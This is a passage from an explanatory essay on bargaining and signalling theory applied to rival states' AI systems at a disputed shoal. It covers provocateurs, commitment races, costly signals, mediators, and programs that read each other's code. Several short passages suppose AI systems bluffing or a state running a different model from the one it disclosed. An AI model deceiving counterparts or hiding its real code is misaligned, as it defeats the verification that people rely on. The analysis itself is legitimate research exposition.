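The provocateur also has to know A's intentions. If it guesses wrong, it may get A attacked without getting A to fight, which is its worst outcome. Baliga and Sjöström find that guessing is more likely to benefit the provocateur when tension is already high. They also show that a second provocateur, in B, could make peace either more or less likely, because its messages reveal something about B. In the example, adding this second provocateur would reduce the chance of peace from 22% to 16%.

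The paper's historical cases include the December 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. Pakistan's president had been trying to suppress militant groups, but after India mobilised, he moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. The paper interprets such attacks as weak evidence that Pakistan's leaders don't already want war, since nobody would need to provoke them if they did. The case fits the theory but doesn't test it, and an armed attack is much more than a message. The paper does show that the result still holds when provoking a conflict harms the provoker, as long as the harm isn't too great.

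Talking can make a conflict more likely when a rival doesn't know who is speaking. Provocateurs gain extra power when the rival can't tell their actions from those of the leadership. In January 1965, for example, US patrols went back into the Tonkin Gulf to provoke a North Vietnamese attack, and the North Vietnamese probably could not tell whether Washington had approved this. B's system could likewise be unable to tell whether a hostile message came from A's command or from one of its units.

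### Provocateurs in the laboratory

An experiment in Mexico City in 2015 tested the theory on 200 people. Two players each chose whether to attack or hold, although the instructions used neutral labels. If both held, each got 95 points. If only one held, that player got 10. An attacker got 95 points, or 105 if the other player held, minus a penalty between 0 and 95 that only the attacker knew. In theory, players should attack whenever their penalty is below 47.5, which happens half the time.

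Some people played in pairs. Others played in groups of three, in which the third player knew the first player's cost and sent a public message, hawkish or dovish, before the other two chose. This third player was either a peacemaker, who earned more if both held, or a provocateur, who earned more if the first player attacked and the second held. Everyone knew which. These are the results from the first twelve paid rounds:

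| Third party | Messages that were hawkish | Choices to attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.4% |
| Peacemaker | 8.9% | 18.5% |
| Provocateur | 49.5% | 33.8% |

The theory predicts that provocateurs will send hawkish messages only when the first player's cost is in the middle range, which is about 11% of the time. They sent them about half the time, with no detectable relation to that cost, so the messages revealed nothing about the first player.

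Players responded to the messages anyway. They attacked more after a hawkish message, and less after a dovish one, than pairs with no third party did. Whether a dovish message came from a peacemaker or a provocateur made no significant difference. The researchers explain that the messages worked as suggestions, because most players wanted to do whatever the other player did and a public message gave them both something to follow.

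So a third party can push two rivals towards a fight, but apparently through simpler psychology than Baliga and Sjöström's theory assumes. The provocateurs had almost no effect on average, probably because half of their messages were calming. The peacemakers cut attacks by half, although in theory their messages should have had no effect. These results are at least as encouraging for communication as they are worrying. But the peacemakers' influence may depend on the players' inexperience. People who had already played 13 rounds in pairs did not behave significantly differently after a peacemaker's hawkish messages than after dovish ones.

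### Arming because talks are coming

The discussion so far has assumed that the rivals' weapons are fixed. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2017), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, consider what happens if each side chooses whether to arm, expecting talks to follow. They find that talks can make war less likely in any given dispute but more frequent overall.

In their model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and each has secretly decided beforehand whether to arm. War destroys part of the prize, and an armed side is likely to beat an unarmed one. Suppose that 0.8 of the prize survives a war, that an armed side beats an unarmed one 80% of the time, that equally matched sides each win half the time, and that arming costs 0.09. An armed side can then expect 0.64 from fighting an unarmed rival and 0.4 from fighting an armed one.

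In the best equilibrium without talks, two unarmed sides split the prize equally. An armed side gets 0.64 of the prize from an unarmed one, which accepts 0.36 to avoid a war it would probably lose. Two armed sides each demand 0.64, and they fight.

Arming therefore gains a side 0.14 against an unarmed rival (0.64 instead of 0.5) but only 0.04 against an armed one (0.4 instead of 0.36), which leads to war. Not every side will arm, because if each knew that the other was armed, they would split the prize without fighting and the weapons would be a waste of money. But some will, because if each knew that the other was unarmed, either could gain by secretly arming. Since some sides arm and others don't, the two choices must be equally good on average. If arming costs 0.09, this happens when an armed side ends up at war half the time, because its average gain is then also 0.09. Armed sides fight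 only each other, so half of all sides must be armed, and a quarter of disputes end in war.

Suppose the two sides can talk before making their demands, and that this lets one in ten armed pairs agree on an equal split. If half of all sides were still armed, war would fall from 25% of disputes to 22.5%. But an armed side would now fight only 45% of the time, so arming would be the better choice and more sides would arm. Sides would keep arming until 55.6% were armed, when an armed side would again fight half the time. War would then break out in 27.8% of disputes.

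If talks reduce the risk of war that an armed side faces, more sides arm until the risk is back where it was, because the cost of arming determines that risk. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that this happens with any direct talks that make peace more likely at every given level of arming, provided that the cost of arming is in a middle range, war isn't too destructive and being armed is a large enough advantage.

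### Why their mediator avoids the problem

A mediator, meaning a third party that receives private reports from both sides and decides what to pass on, can improve on both silence and direct talks in this model. The mediator has no information of its own and can't enforce anything. With the same illustrative numbers, the four cases compare as follows:

| | Sides that arm | Disputes that end in war |
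|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% |
| Direct talks, before arming adjusts | 50% | 22.5% |
| Direct talks, after arming adjusts | 55.6% | 27.8% |
| Mediator, after arming adjusts | 44.4% | 16.7% |

Each side tells the mediator in private whether it is armed. If only one is, the mediator usually proposes that the armed side get 64% of what is in dispute, but about 9% of the time it proposes an equal split. If both are armed, it proposes an equal split about 16% of the time and otherwise ends the talks, and the two sides fight. An armed side that is offered half can't tell whether its rival is armed. The mediator sets the 9% and 16% chances so that an armed side is just willing to accept half.

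As a result, armed sides get no more on average than they would by fighting, while unarmed sides sometimes get half the prize instead of 0.36, which makes arming less attractive. Direct talks can't do this, because an unarmed side that admits its weakness to an armed rival has to settle for 0.36. Meirowitz and colleagues note that the mediator discourages arming without trying to. It aims only to settle the dispute in front of it, but to get honest reports it has to make pretending to be strong unrewarding, which makes becoming strong unrewarding too.

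The mediator must be willing to walk away, or unarmed sides would all claim to be armed. The rivals must also be unlikely to reach a deal on their own after the mediator leaves. Meirowitz and colleagues say that their results still hold if there is a small chance that either condition fails.

The strongest reply to the argument against direct talks is that if both patrols at the shoal already have their weapons, opening a channel today can only reduce the risk of a fight there. Any harm would come later, when the two states choose their next generation of drones, and only if they base that choice partly on whether they expect to talk. A state that arms mainly against some other enemy might not change its choice at all.

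The argument also depends on each side arming in secret. This is more plausible for software than for hardware such as warships, since B can count A's drones but can't easily see whether A has improved their targeting. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections or spying would increase or reduce arming.

### When a failed overture becomes public

A failed attempt at peace can also affect later attempts. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) models a long feud between two groups. In each period, an experienced member of one group meets a newcomer from the other. Each group is either normal, meaning it prefers peace if it expects peace, or bad, meaning it always attacks. Neither group knows which kind the other is. Each member remembers only whether the last opponent seemed to attack, and is sometimes wrong.

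Before they act, the experienced member can send a private reassurance that, unlike the messages in the previous section, has a downside for the sender. At the shoal, A's system might reveal exactly where its drones are, which would help B if a fight broke out. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov find that messages with no downside would be useless here, because every sender, even one from a bad group, wants the newcomer to hold. They suggest that such messages might help if the newcomer could answer, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model of two rivals who both speak.

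As long as the reassurances stay private, they make two normal groups less likely to start fighting. But Gyarmathy and Lukyanov find that once a fight has begun, it lasts as long as it would have without messages. It ends only when a newcomer mistakes an attack for restraint and carries that memory into the next meeting. If this happens 5% of the time, the average conflict lasts twenty periods.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then add a small chance that a reassurance and its outcome leak. If peace followed, later members of both groups have a public reason to trust each other. If fighting followed, newcomers are less willing to believe later reassurances, and the conflict lasts longer. In the extreme case, one leaked success brings permanent peace (a "peace trap") and one leaked failure brings permanent war (a "conflict trap"). Both traps are possible however small the chance of a leak. They therefore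 recommend private channels unless the public can be relied on to build on a single success.

This is a working paper, and its proofs have at least two problems. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov claim that a normal member with a calm memory would never give anything up to send a reassurance, but the inequality in their proof is reversed. Such a member has less reason to think that the other group is bad, so it expects to gain more from a reassurance than a member with an alarming memory does. The second problem is in their argument that leaks prolong conflicts, which uses a case where a normal sender offers reassurance and then attacks. A newcomer who understood this would always attack too, but the argument requires the newcomer to sometimes hold back.

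Public failures plausibly breed distrust regardless of these details, but the exact claim that private messages leave the length of a conflict unchanged depends on them. Even if the proofs were repaired, the conflict trap would still depend on everyone expecting one failure to rule out peace for good. The peace trap shows that the same groups could have more optimistic expectations.

### Threats and the race to commit

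Threats can make conflict more likely even without fear, secrecy or leaks. In the game of chicken from the first section, each side gets 3 if both hold and 0 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose first that the two sides can't communicate and neither has any reason to expect the other to give way. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each attacks half the time, so both attack 25% of the time, and each gets 2 on average.

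Now suppose A can commit to attacking by locking its system, in a way that B can check. Once B knows this, it gets 1 by holding and 0 by attacking, so it holds. A gets 4 without a fight, but only because B received the message. This is why the economist Thomas Schelling thought that being unreachable could protect the target of a threat. If B has switched off its receiver and A knows it, A gains nothing from locking its system, and B gets its usual average of 2 instead of 1.

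But A has to know that B's receiver is off. If A wrongly thinks B has heard the threat, it will attack expecting B to hold, and half the time B will attack too. B therefore has to tell A before switching its receiver off, or make it obvious in some other way.

The danger is greater if both sides can make such threats. Suppose each must decide whether to lock its system before it hears what the other has done. If only one locks, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both lock, they fight and get 0. If neither locks, they play the original game and get 2 on average. In the equilibrium where both sides are equally likely to lock, each does so with a probability of two thirds, because either choice then yields 1.33 on average. Both sides lock 44% of the time. They also fight in a quarter of the 11% of cases in which neither locks, so the total chance of mutual attack is about 47%.

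The channel nearly doubled the chance of conflict and cut each side's average payoff from 2 to 1.33, even though every message was true. Each side wanted to commit first, and each sent its threat before receiving the other's. If one side were clearly faster, the slower side would hear the threat in time and give way. The worst case is two systems that can both commit irreversibly before a message arrives, which is easier to imagine for software than for governments.

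This argument has two limits. First, rivals may settle into an equilibrium in which only one side makes threats and the other always gives way, for example if both accept that whoever reached the shoal first may stay. Second, and more importantly, the argument depends on the payoffs. In the stag hunt, a side that locks itself into attacking makes its rival attack too and gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had from peace. In the prisoner's dilemma, a commitment to attack changes nothing, because the rival already expects an attack. A checkable commitment to hold if and only if the other side holds would help there, because both sides would then have a reason to hold, and each would get 3 instead of 1. Rivals can therefore use the same means of commitment and the same channel to make either threats or promises.

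### When the truth provokes an attack

Even honest, checkable information can lead to war, as Baliga and Sjöström show in *The Hobbesian Trap* with a model of arms inspections. A large power is deciding whether to attack a small country that may have weapons of mass destruction. The small country doesn't know why the large power might attack. Weapons will deter a greedy power that wants the country's resources, but they will provoke a fearful one that worries the weapons will reach terrorists.

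Suppose a small country faces a power that is equally likely to be greedy or fearful. A greedy power attacks if it thinks the chance that the country is armed is below 30%, and a fearful one attacks if it thinks the chance is 60% or more. If the country runs a weapons programme with a 40% chance of success and keeps the result secret, neither kind of power attacks. If inspectors publish the result, a fearful power attacks if the country is armed and a greedy one attacks if it isn't, so the chance of an attack rises from zero to 50%.

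Baliga and Sjöström suggest this may help explain Saddam Hussein's secrecy. He had such weapons in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and he didn't reveal the truth in either period.

The result depends on two conditions. First, there must be some level of doubt about whether the small country is armed that keeps both kinds of power from attacking. If the greedy power attacked when it put the chance of weapons below 60%, and the fearful one when it put the chance above 30%, secrecy couldn't keep both away. Second, the small country must be unsure about the large power's motive. If it knew the power was fearful, it would invite inspectors whenever it was unarmed, so silence would reveal that it had weapons. If it knew the power was greedy, it would show any weapons it had, so silence would reveal that it had none.

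## What would make a rival's message believable?

B's system should believe a message if an honest rival would send it and a lying one would not. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is the standard account of why rivals find this so hard to arrange. It starts from a puzzle: war destroys things the two sides could have shared, so some peaceful deal should leave both better off.

Suppose the shoal is worth 100 to each state, a war would cost each 20, and each would win half the time. Fighting is worth 30 on average to either side (half of 100, minus 20). Any split that gives each side more than 30 is better for both than war, so A's share can be anything between 30 and 70. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize, A's share can lie anywhere between p − cA and p + cB.

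The range exists as long as neither side enjoys gambling and the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks states can nearly always divide a prize in principle, because they can add money or concessions on other issues.

### Why the two sides miss the deal

Now suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. A weak B wins half the time, so A can demand up to 70. A strong B wins 80% of the time and can expect 60 from fighting, so it accepts only if A demands 40 or less.

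Suppose A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong. Demanding 40 earns A 40 for certain. Demanding 70 earns 70 from a weak B but leads to a fight with a strong one, which earns A nothing (20% of 100, minus 20). The average is 52.5, so A demands 70, and the two sides fight a quarter of the time. If A had known that B was strong, both would have done better with a split of 30 for A and 70 for B.

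If B simply says that it is strong, A ignores the claim, because a weak B would say the same. A weak B would get 60 instead of 30 if A believed it. Fearon proves that in this kind of bargaining, an announcement alone does not change the risk of war unless A picks its demands at random.

In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin because Russia would have given the same warning even if it had meant to back down.

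This result is harsher than Baliga and Sjöström's because the two sides are dividing a prize, and each always wants the other to accept less. Fearon thinks that two states in a pure stag hunt could easily settle the matter by talking. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, accepts that his conditions are necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. It compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

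### Paying to be believed

The remedies are easier to compare if A's doubt is about how much B cares. Suppose A will seize the shoal unless it expects B to fight for it, and B is either determined or half-hearted:

| What happens | Worth to a determined B | Worth to a half-hearted B |
|---|---|---|
| B keeps the shoal without a fight | 100 | 20 |
| B fights for it | 20 | −20 |
| B gives it up | 0 | 0 |

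Either kind of B would say "we will fight" if saying so were free and A believed it. But suppose B stations ships at the shoal, at a cost of 25. A determined B ends up with 75, more than the 20 it would get from fighting. A half-hearted B would spend 25 to keep something worth 20. A can therefore conclude from the ships that B is determined. The ships are a costly signal, meaning one that a bluffer would lose more than it gained by imitating. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and creating domestic political costs.

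The domestic costs, known as audience costs, arise when a leader publicly vows to fight and voters would punish a retreat. B incurs them only if it backs down. If backing down would lower B's payoff by 25, even a half-hearted B would rather fight, for a payoff of −20, so A has a reason to stay away whichever kind of B it faces.

A may come despite the vow. If there is a 10% chance of this, a half-hearted B still makes the vow, because it gains 16 on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20). One time in ten, it then fights a war it would have avoided by keeping quiet and giving up the shoal. A can tell from the vow which kind of B it faces only if A comes anyway more than half the time, because a half-hearted B prefers silence only then. More generally, Fearon notes that a signal is often informative precisely because it carries a real risk of war, so costly signals can make war more likely.

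They are most dangerous when attacking first brings a large advantage. Take the two equal sides again, with war costing each 20. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, each side needs more than 45 to refrain from attacking, and the bargaining range shrinks from 30–70 to 45–55. If the chance rises above 70%, no split will give both sides enough to refrain from attacking, even if each knows everything about the other. Fearon calls this a commitment problem because neither side can credibly promise not to attack. He suggests that in 1914, when leaders believed strongly in striking first, relatively few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war.

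### A reputation for honesty

Rivals who meet repeatedly can make their messages believable with less sacrifice. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, credits the political scientist Anne Sartori with showing that states can make private messages believable because they want to be believed in later disputes. Suppose a bluff would gain B 20 today, A would find it out half the time, and being believed is worth 5 to B in each later dispute. If B expects ten more disputes, it would lose an average of 25 in credibility by bluffing, so it does better to be honest. If it expects only four, it would lose an average of 10, so it does better to bluff.

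Scholars disagree about how much such reputations have mattered in practice, though Trager thinks the historical record supports their importance. A reputation for toughness has a different effect. Fearon notes that a leader may choose a costly war over a compromise so that other states don't conclude he is reluctant to fight. He adds that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

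### When a free threat is informative

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately and delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It had made no public vow and spent nothing, and the reply was too vague to put much of its reputation at risk. Yet Russia believed it, and according to one Russian diplomat, this was why his government gave up the idea of declaring war on Austria-Hungary.

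Trager's explanation is that even a hint of a threat might have driven Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main enemy, and Germany would not have taken that risk if it had cared little about Austria. In most earlier models, including Fearon's, a threatened state could only give way or stand firm. In Trager's model it can also prepare for a conflict, for instance by finding allies, building weapons or mobilising, and it may then start the war itself.

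Suppose B threatens to fight for the shoal. Half the time, A backs off. The other half, A arms and comes anyway, and B loses 30 in later disputes whether or not it fights now. A half-hearted B gains 20 if A backs off, so making the threat would lose it 5 on average (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30). It stays silent and gives up the shoal instead. A determined B gains 100 if A backs off and 20 if it fights, so making the threat gains it 45 on average (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (20 − 30)), compared with 20 if it fights without threatening first. A should believe the threat because only a determined B would make it, even though sending the message carries no direct penalty.

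The same risk can keep a state from making a threat it would carry out. Suppose a threat would make A back off only one time in ten. A determined B would get just 1 on average by making it, so it would do better to hide its intentions and get 20 by fighting an unprepared A. One time in ten, a threat would have prevented that war. Trager finds wars of this kind in some equilibria, although in his simulations free diplomatic messages reduce the likelihood of conflict.

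A believable threat may also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Trager writes that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 precisely because it found American threats credible and was unwilling to give in. At the shoal, B's threat would be believable because it risks prompting A to prepare, but A's best preparation might be to fire first.

### What a mediator can leave out

Rivals may also be more honest with a third party than with each other. In Meirowitz and colleagues' model, the mediator sometimes concealed from a strong side that its rival was weak, which discouraged both sides from arming. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2009) takes each side's strength as fixed and examines when such a mediator prevents more wars than direct talks do.

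Suppose a war would reduce the value of the shoal from 100 to 70, a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, and each side has a 20% chance of being strong. A strong side can then expect 56 from fighting a weak one, and two equally matched sides can expect 35 each.

In direct talks, a strong side is tempted to pretend to be weak. If its rival turns out to be strong, the pretence makes a fight less likely. If its rival turns out to be weak, it can attack and get 56 instead of accepting half. Honesty is worthwhile for a strong side only if it gets a larger share for admitting its strength. That larger share tempts weak sides to exaggerate their strength, and only a greater risk of war deters them.

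A mediator can make it less attractive for a strong side to pose as weak. When both sides privately report that they are weak, the mediator proposes an equal split 73% of the time and a 56–44 split otherwise, choosing at random who gets more. A strong side that has posed as weak and is offered 44 can't tell whether its rival is strong or weak. It does best to accept, so it sometimes gets 44 when it could have got 56 by attacking a weak rival. This gives strong sides less reason to lie, so the mediator can offer them less for telling the truth.

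| | Disputes that end in war |
|---|---|
| No talks | 20% |
| Direct talks in which both sides are honest | 5.5% |
| Mediator | 3.3% |

Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator improves on direct talks when war would be very destructive, or when the two sides are very unsure of each other's strength. In both cases, the mediator helps by sometimes leaving a side unsure whether its rival is weak. A mediator with the power to enforce a settlement would do no better than one without it.

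This mediator must be unbiased and, like the one in Meirowitz and colleagues' model, willing to break off talks. With the numbers above, it does so five times out of six when both sides report that they are strong. Few real mediators would break off talks that often between two states close to war. A program could follow such a rule every time, but both rivals would have to trust it to keep their secrets and favour neither side.

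### Who would punish a machine for bluffing?

Ships at the shoal are just as good a signal whether a captain or an AI system commands them, because the state pays for them either way. But B can't station ships in twenty seconds. The things its system could do in that time, such as running more copies of itself, cost so little that a bluffer could do them too.

Audience costs carry over less easily. Fearon points out that they require a leader who acts for other people and whom those people can punish. An AI system has no office that voters can take away, and the public may never see what it sent over a private channel. The penalty would have to fall on the government, which could blame a failed bluff on a malfunction. A government could give up that excuse by declaring in advance that it will stand by every message its system sends, but it would then have to stand by the system's mistakes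 too.

Reputation depends on whether B judges A's individual models or the government that deploys them. In the earlier example, honesty was worthwhile with ten disputes ahead but not with four. If A replaces its model after every four disputes, and B judges each model separately, no model has enough disputes ahead to make honesty worthwhile. B could instead hold A's government responsible for every model it deploys, which would give the government a reason to train them all to be honest. The old model's record would still be a poor guide to the new one if the training had changed.

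A reputation could be stronger if copies of the same model direct every patrol. B could then learn something about all of them from a bluff it detects at one shoal, so A would have more to lose from a single lie. But A could give one copy different instructions from the rest, and B would have no way of knowing.

Trager's mechanism may carry over best to AI systems because it doesn't require anyone to punish the machine. The rival's reaction, such as a new alliance or a larger fleet, deters bluffing. But this works only if B's system takes those consequences into account and A knows that it does. A system trained only to win the immediate encounter would make threats freely, and A would be right to ignore them.

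*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes more general ways to achieve cooperation: repeating the game, adding outside rewards or penalties, and making conditional commitments binding. Software might be better than governments at making such commitments binding.

### Programs that read each other's code

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces conditional commitment back at least to Schelling, who wrote in 1956 about bargainers who commit themselves to a conditional choice. Later theorists let computer programs make the commitments. Suppose A and B each let a program decide for them in the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A and B could both submit a program that holds its fire if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise attacks. Both programs then hold their fire, and neither A nor B can gain by submitting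 a different one. But if the two programs differ by a single character, both attack.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies less strict programs. Each one searches for a mathematical proof of what the other will do, up to a certain proof length. A cautious program attacks unless it can prove that the other will hold, while a trusting program holds unless it can prove that the other will attack.

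If the search is long enough, two trusting programs attack and two cautious ones hold, the opposite of what one would expect. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two cautious programs would do, and about 95% guessed wrong. Most expected that each program would have to prove that the other had proved that the first had proved something, and so on without end, until both ran out of time and attacked.

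A result in logic called Löb's theorem avoids the regress. Under the theorem, if one can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", one can also prove X. Let X be "both cautious programs will hold". If there were a short enough proof of X, both programs would find it and hold, which would make X true. Anyone who reads the code can verify this, so by the theorem there is a proof of X. Both programs find the proof and hold. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem that applies to searches of limited length. The same argument works for two trusting programs with "both will attack" as X, so they find a proof of that and attack.

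Transparency can lead to conflict. Two trusting programs with a very short search find no proof that the other will attack, so both hold, but once they can analyse each other thoroughly, both attack. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first consider becoming more like the cautious program. That program is also safe to use because, as long as its proofs are sound, it never holds while its opponent attacks.

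The result doesn't require certainty. If each program holds with probability 95% after proving that the other is at least 95% likely to hold, both hold at least 90% of the time. But each program must see the code that the other is actually running and have time to find the proof. Trying every possible text in order would take far longer than twenty seconds, though a program that happened to try the right proof first would finish almost at once. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a smarter search would work on an ordinary computer, but leave this as an open problem.

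### Revealing a secret on conditions

In the prisoner's dilemma, both programs know the payoffs, but the strong B that fought because A mistook it for a weak one needed to prove its strength. It could let A's inspectors in, but they might discover where its defences are weakest. Suppose A then offered B the 60 it could have won by fighting, but also struck the weak point, and B lost 15. B would end up with 45, so it does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

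Fearon describes a real case from 1904, when Russia was confident that it could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan was willing to compromise, and might have got better terms if Russia had known how strong Japan was. But the Russians had no reason to believe a mere claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses a similar example to show that being able to prove the truth isn't always enough to prevent a war.

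*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that in some equilibria, being able to disclose evidence leaves a party worse off than if it could disclose nothing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. B's program would reveal B's strength and weak point only if A's program was bound to offer B 70 and not to exploit the weak point. A would then get 30 instead of nothing, and B would get 70 instead of 60. If A submitted any other program, B's would reveal nothing and fight. They prove that with such programs the two sides can reach any feasible outcome that each prefers to being punished for cheating. This includes every outcome that wastes nothing.

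As with the cautious programs, each side waits for the other to go first. DiGiovanni and Clifton break the deadlock by having each program simulate the other, with a small chance at every step that it cooperates without checking. The programs share a source of random numbers so that they skip the check at the same time. If the chance is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by exploiting this.

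Some laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to whether a sender can commit and whether its messages can be verified. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tests a theory in which commitment increases the information conveyed when the receiver can't verify messages, and reduces it when the receiver can. Without verification, a sender has to commit to honest reporting before the receiver will believe it. With verification, the receiver treats silence as bad news, which pushes the sender to reveal everything unless a commitment lets it hold something back. Participants' behaviour matched the direction of the main predictions, though not everyone followed the theory.

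### Why a neural network does not qualify yet

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough, or good enough at conditional commitment, to meet their assumptions. A large neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that it learned in training, and nobody can read a rule such as "hold if B holds" from them. Any commitments it has made are implicit in those numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that two separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

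Critch and colleagues' cautious program would attack such a network even if the network were certain not to attack, because the program could not prove this in time. It cooperates only with opponents that are both peaceful and easy to analyze.

A also has to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs. It could send B a peaceful model and load a different one onto its drones. If A shares its real model, B may be able to extract secrets that A wanted to disclose only under certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both systems in a sealed computer, where they can inspect each other and report only what each side has agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the computer deletes everything inside it. Two militaries would first have to agree on who builds that computer.

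DiGiovanni and Clifton think their scheme could include neural networks. Most of the program would be ordinary code, and the network would supply only the decisions about what to do. Something similar might work at the shoal on a smaller scale. A short, readable program could stop A's drones from firing within five kilometres of B's patrol unless B fired first, whatever the network's output. B would then need to understand only that program, not the network, but it would still need proof that every drone was running the program.

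## Does exchanging more messages, and faster, help?

Even if every message is honest and both sides know it, unreliable delivery can stop them from acting together. In the coordinated-attack problem, the classic illustration, two divisions of an army wait on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The first general sends a messenger to propose attacking at dawn, but the enemy may capture him on the way, so the general won't attack until he hears that the message arrived. The second general sends a confirmation, but he won't attack until he knows it arrived, and so on.

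No number of messages can guarantee that two generals attack together if any message might be lost. Suppose they plan to attack once five messages have arrived. The general who sends the fifth must attack without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must then attack even if it didn't, to avoid leaving the sender to attack alone, so the fifth message is unnecessary. The same argument removes the fourth message, and eventually the first. The generals lack common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Rivals who want to stop fighting have the same problem, because a side that stands down alone is exposed.

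### The electronic mail game

Unlike the generals, who demand certainty, real commanders accept some risk. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) showed that two players who accept risk can still fail to act together.

Suppose A and B are negotiating a truce at the shoal, with a 40% chance of success, and only A's system receives the result directly. If there is a truce and both patrols stand down, each side gains 1. A side loses 2 if it stands down alone or when there is no truce. Staying on alert is worth 0. Even with a truce, a side should therefore stand down only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

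If the talks succeed, A's machine automatically sends a message. B's machine automatically confirms it, A's machine confirms the confirmation, and they continue until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a small probability e of failing to arrive, here 10%. Each side can see how many messages its own machine has sent.

The reasoning below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, with different numbers. If the talks fail, A's system stays on alert. If B's system receives no message, either the talks failed (60%) or they succeeded and the first message was lost (10% of 40%, or 4%). Failure is then about 94% likely (60/64), so B's system stays on alert too.

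Now suppose the talks succeeded, but A's system has received no confirmation. Either its own message went missing, with probability e, or that message arrived and the confirmation went missing, with probability (1 − e)e. The chance that its own message went missing is therefore:

e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e)

If A's system receives no confirmation, the chance that its own message was lost, rather than B's reply, is 52.6% when each message has a 10% chance of being lost, and just above one half even when that chance is one in a million. If A's message was lost, B's system has received nothing and will stay on alert. The chance that B will stand down is therefore below one half, which is too low for A's system to stand down.

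Suppose B's system has received and confirmed the first message but got no reply. By the same calculation, its confirmation was probably lost. A's system would then be in the position just described and would stay on alert, so B's system does too. The same reasoning applies to every further message, so neither side ever stands down, even after two hundred confirmations, when both have known about the truce since the first.

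This depends on the payoffs. If standing down alone meant a loss of 0.5 instead of 2, A's system could stand down without waiting for a confirmation, and B's system could do so as soon as it received the first message.

### How to escape the paradox

Rubinstein called the example paradoxical. People arrange meetings by email every day, usually with a single confirmation. In the stag-hunt experiments described earlier, players often cooperated after one or two messages, although all of those messages arrived. One explanation is that people don't follow the argument through every step. Someone who has seen a dozen confirmations treats the matter as settled and expects the other person to do the same. An AI system that carried out the whole induction could do worse than a person who stopped early.

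The two sides can also agree to stop confirming. If the agreement allows only one message, A's system has no reply to wait for. It knows that the message will arrive 90% of the time, which is above two thirds, so it stands down. B's system does the same if the message arrives. If the agreement allows more messages, whoever sends the last one takes the same 10% risk, and a side that is still expecting a message stays on alert. The table shows the best equilibrium in each case:

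| Messages allowed | Both stand down after a truce | One stands down alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% |
| 3 | 73% | 8% |
| 10 | 35% | 4% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% |

Each extra confirmation is one more message that has to get through before anyone acts. Sending extra copies of a message, by contrast, makes it more likely to get through. If A's machine sends the same message three times and asks for no confirmation, all three copies are lost only once in a thousand times, provided the failures are independent, but a jammer could block all three.

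If sending is voluntary, the two sides can reach the one-message outcome without a formal limit. B's system doesn't confirm and A's system doesn't expect it to, so silence no longer suggests that a message was lost. If sending messages has a drawback, B's system also has a reason to skip an unneeded confirmation. But joint action isn't guaranteed, because the two sides might instead expect confirmations, and then A's system would wait for one. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and that it may hold when the two sides choose strategically whether to communicate.

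A mediator can help by informing both sides at once. *Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003) shows that this allows the players to take the riskier but more rewarding joint action if messages are lost rarely enough. At the shoal, a side that heard from the mediator would be 90% sure that the other had heard too, and would stand down. With these payoffs, this works if fewer than a third of messages are lost.

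Computer networks commonly acknowledge messages automatically, and two military AI systems would probably do the same. Acknowledgements let the sender detect a lost message and resend it. They cause trouble only when the system that decides whether to stand down receives them and treats a missing one as a warning. The designers could have the communications software handle acknowledgements without passing them on to that system, and the two sides could agree in advance which message is the last one that counts.

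The failure in this game is a missed chance to stand down, not an attack. That failure is more serious if the two patrols are already shooting, because they then keep fighting after both systems have learned of the truce.

### Is there time to read the message?

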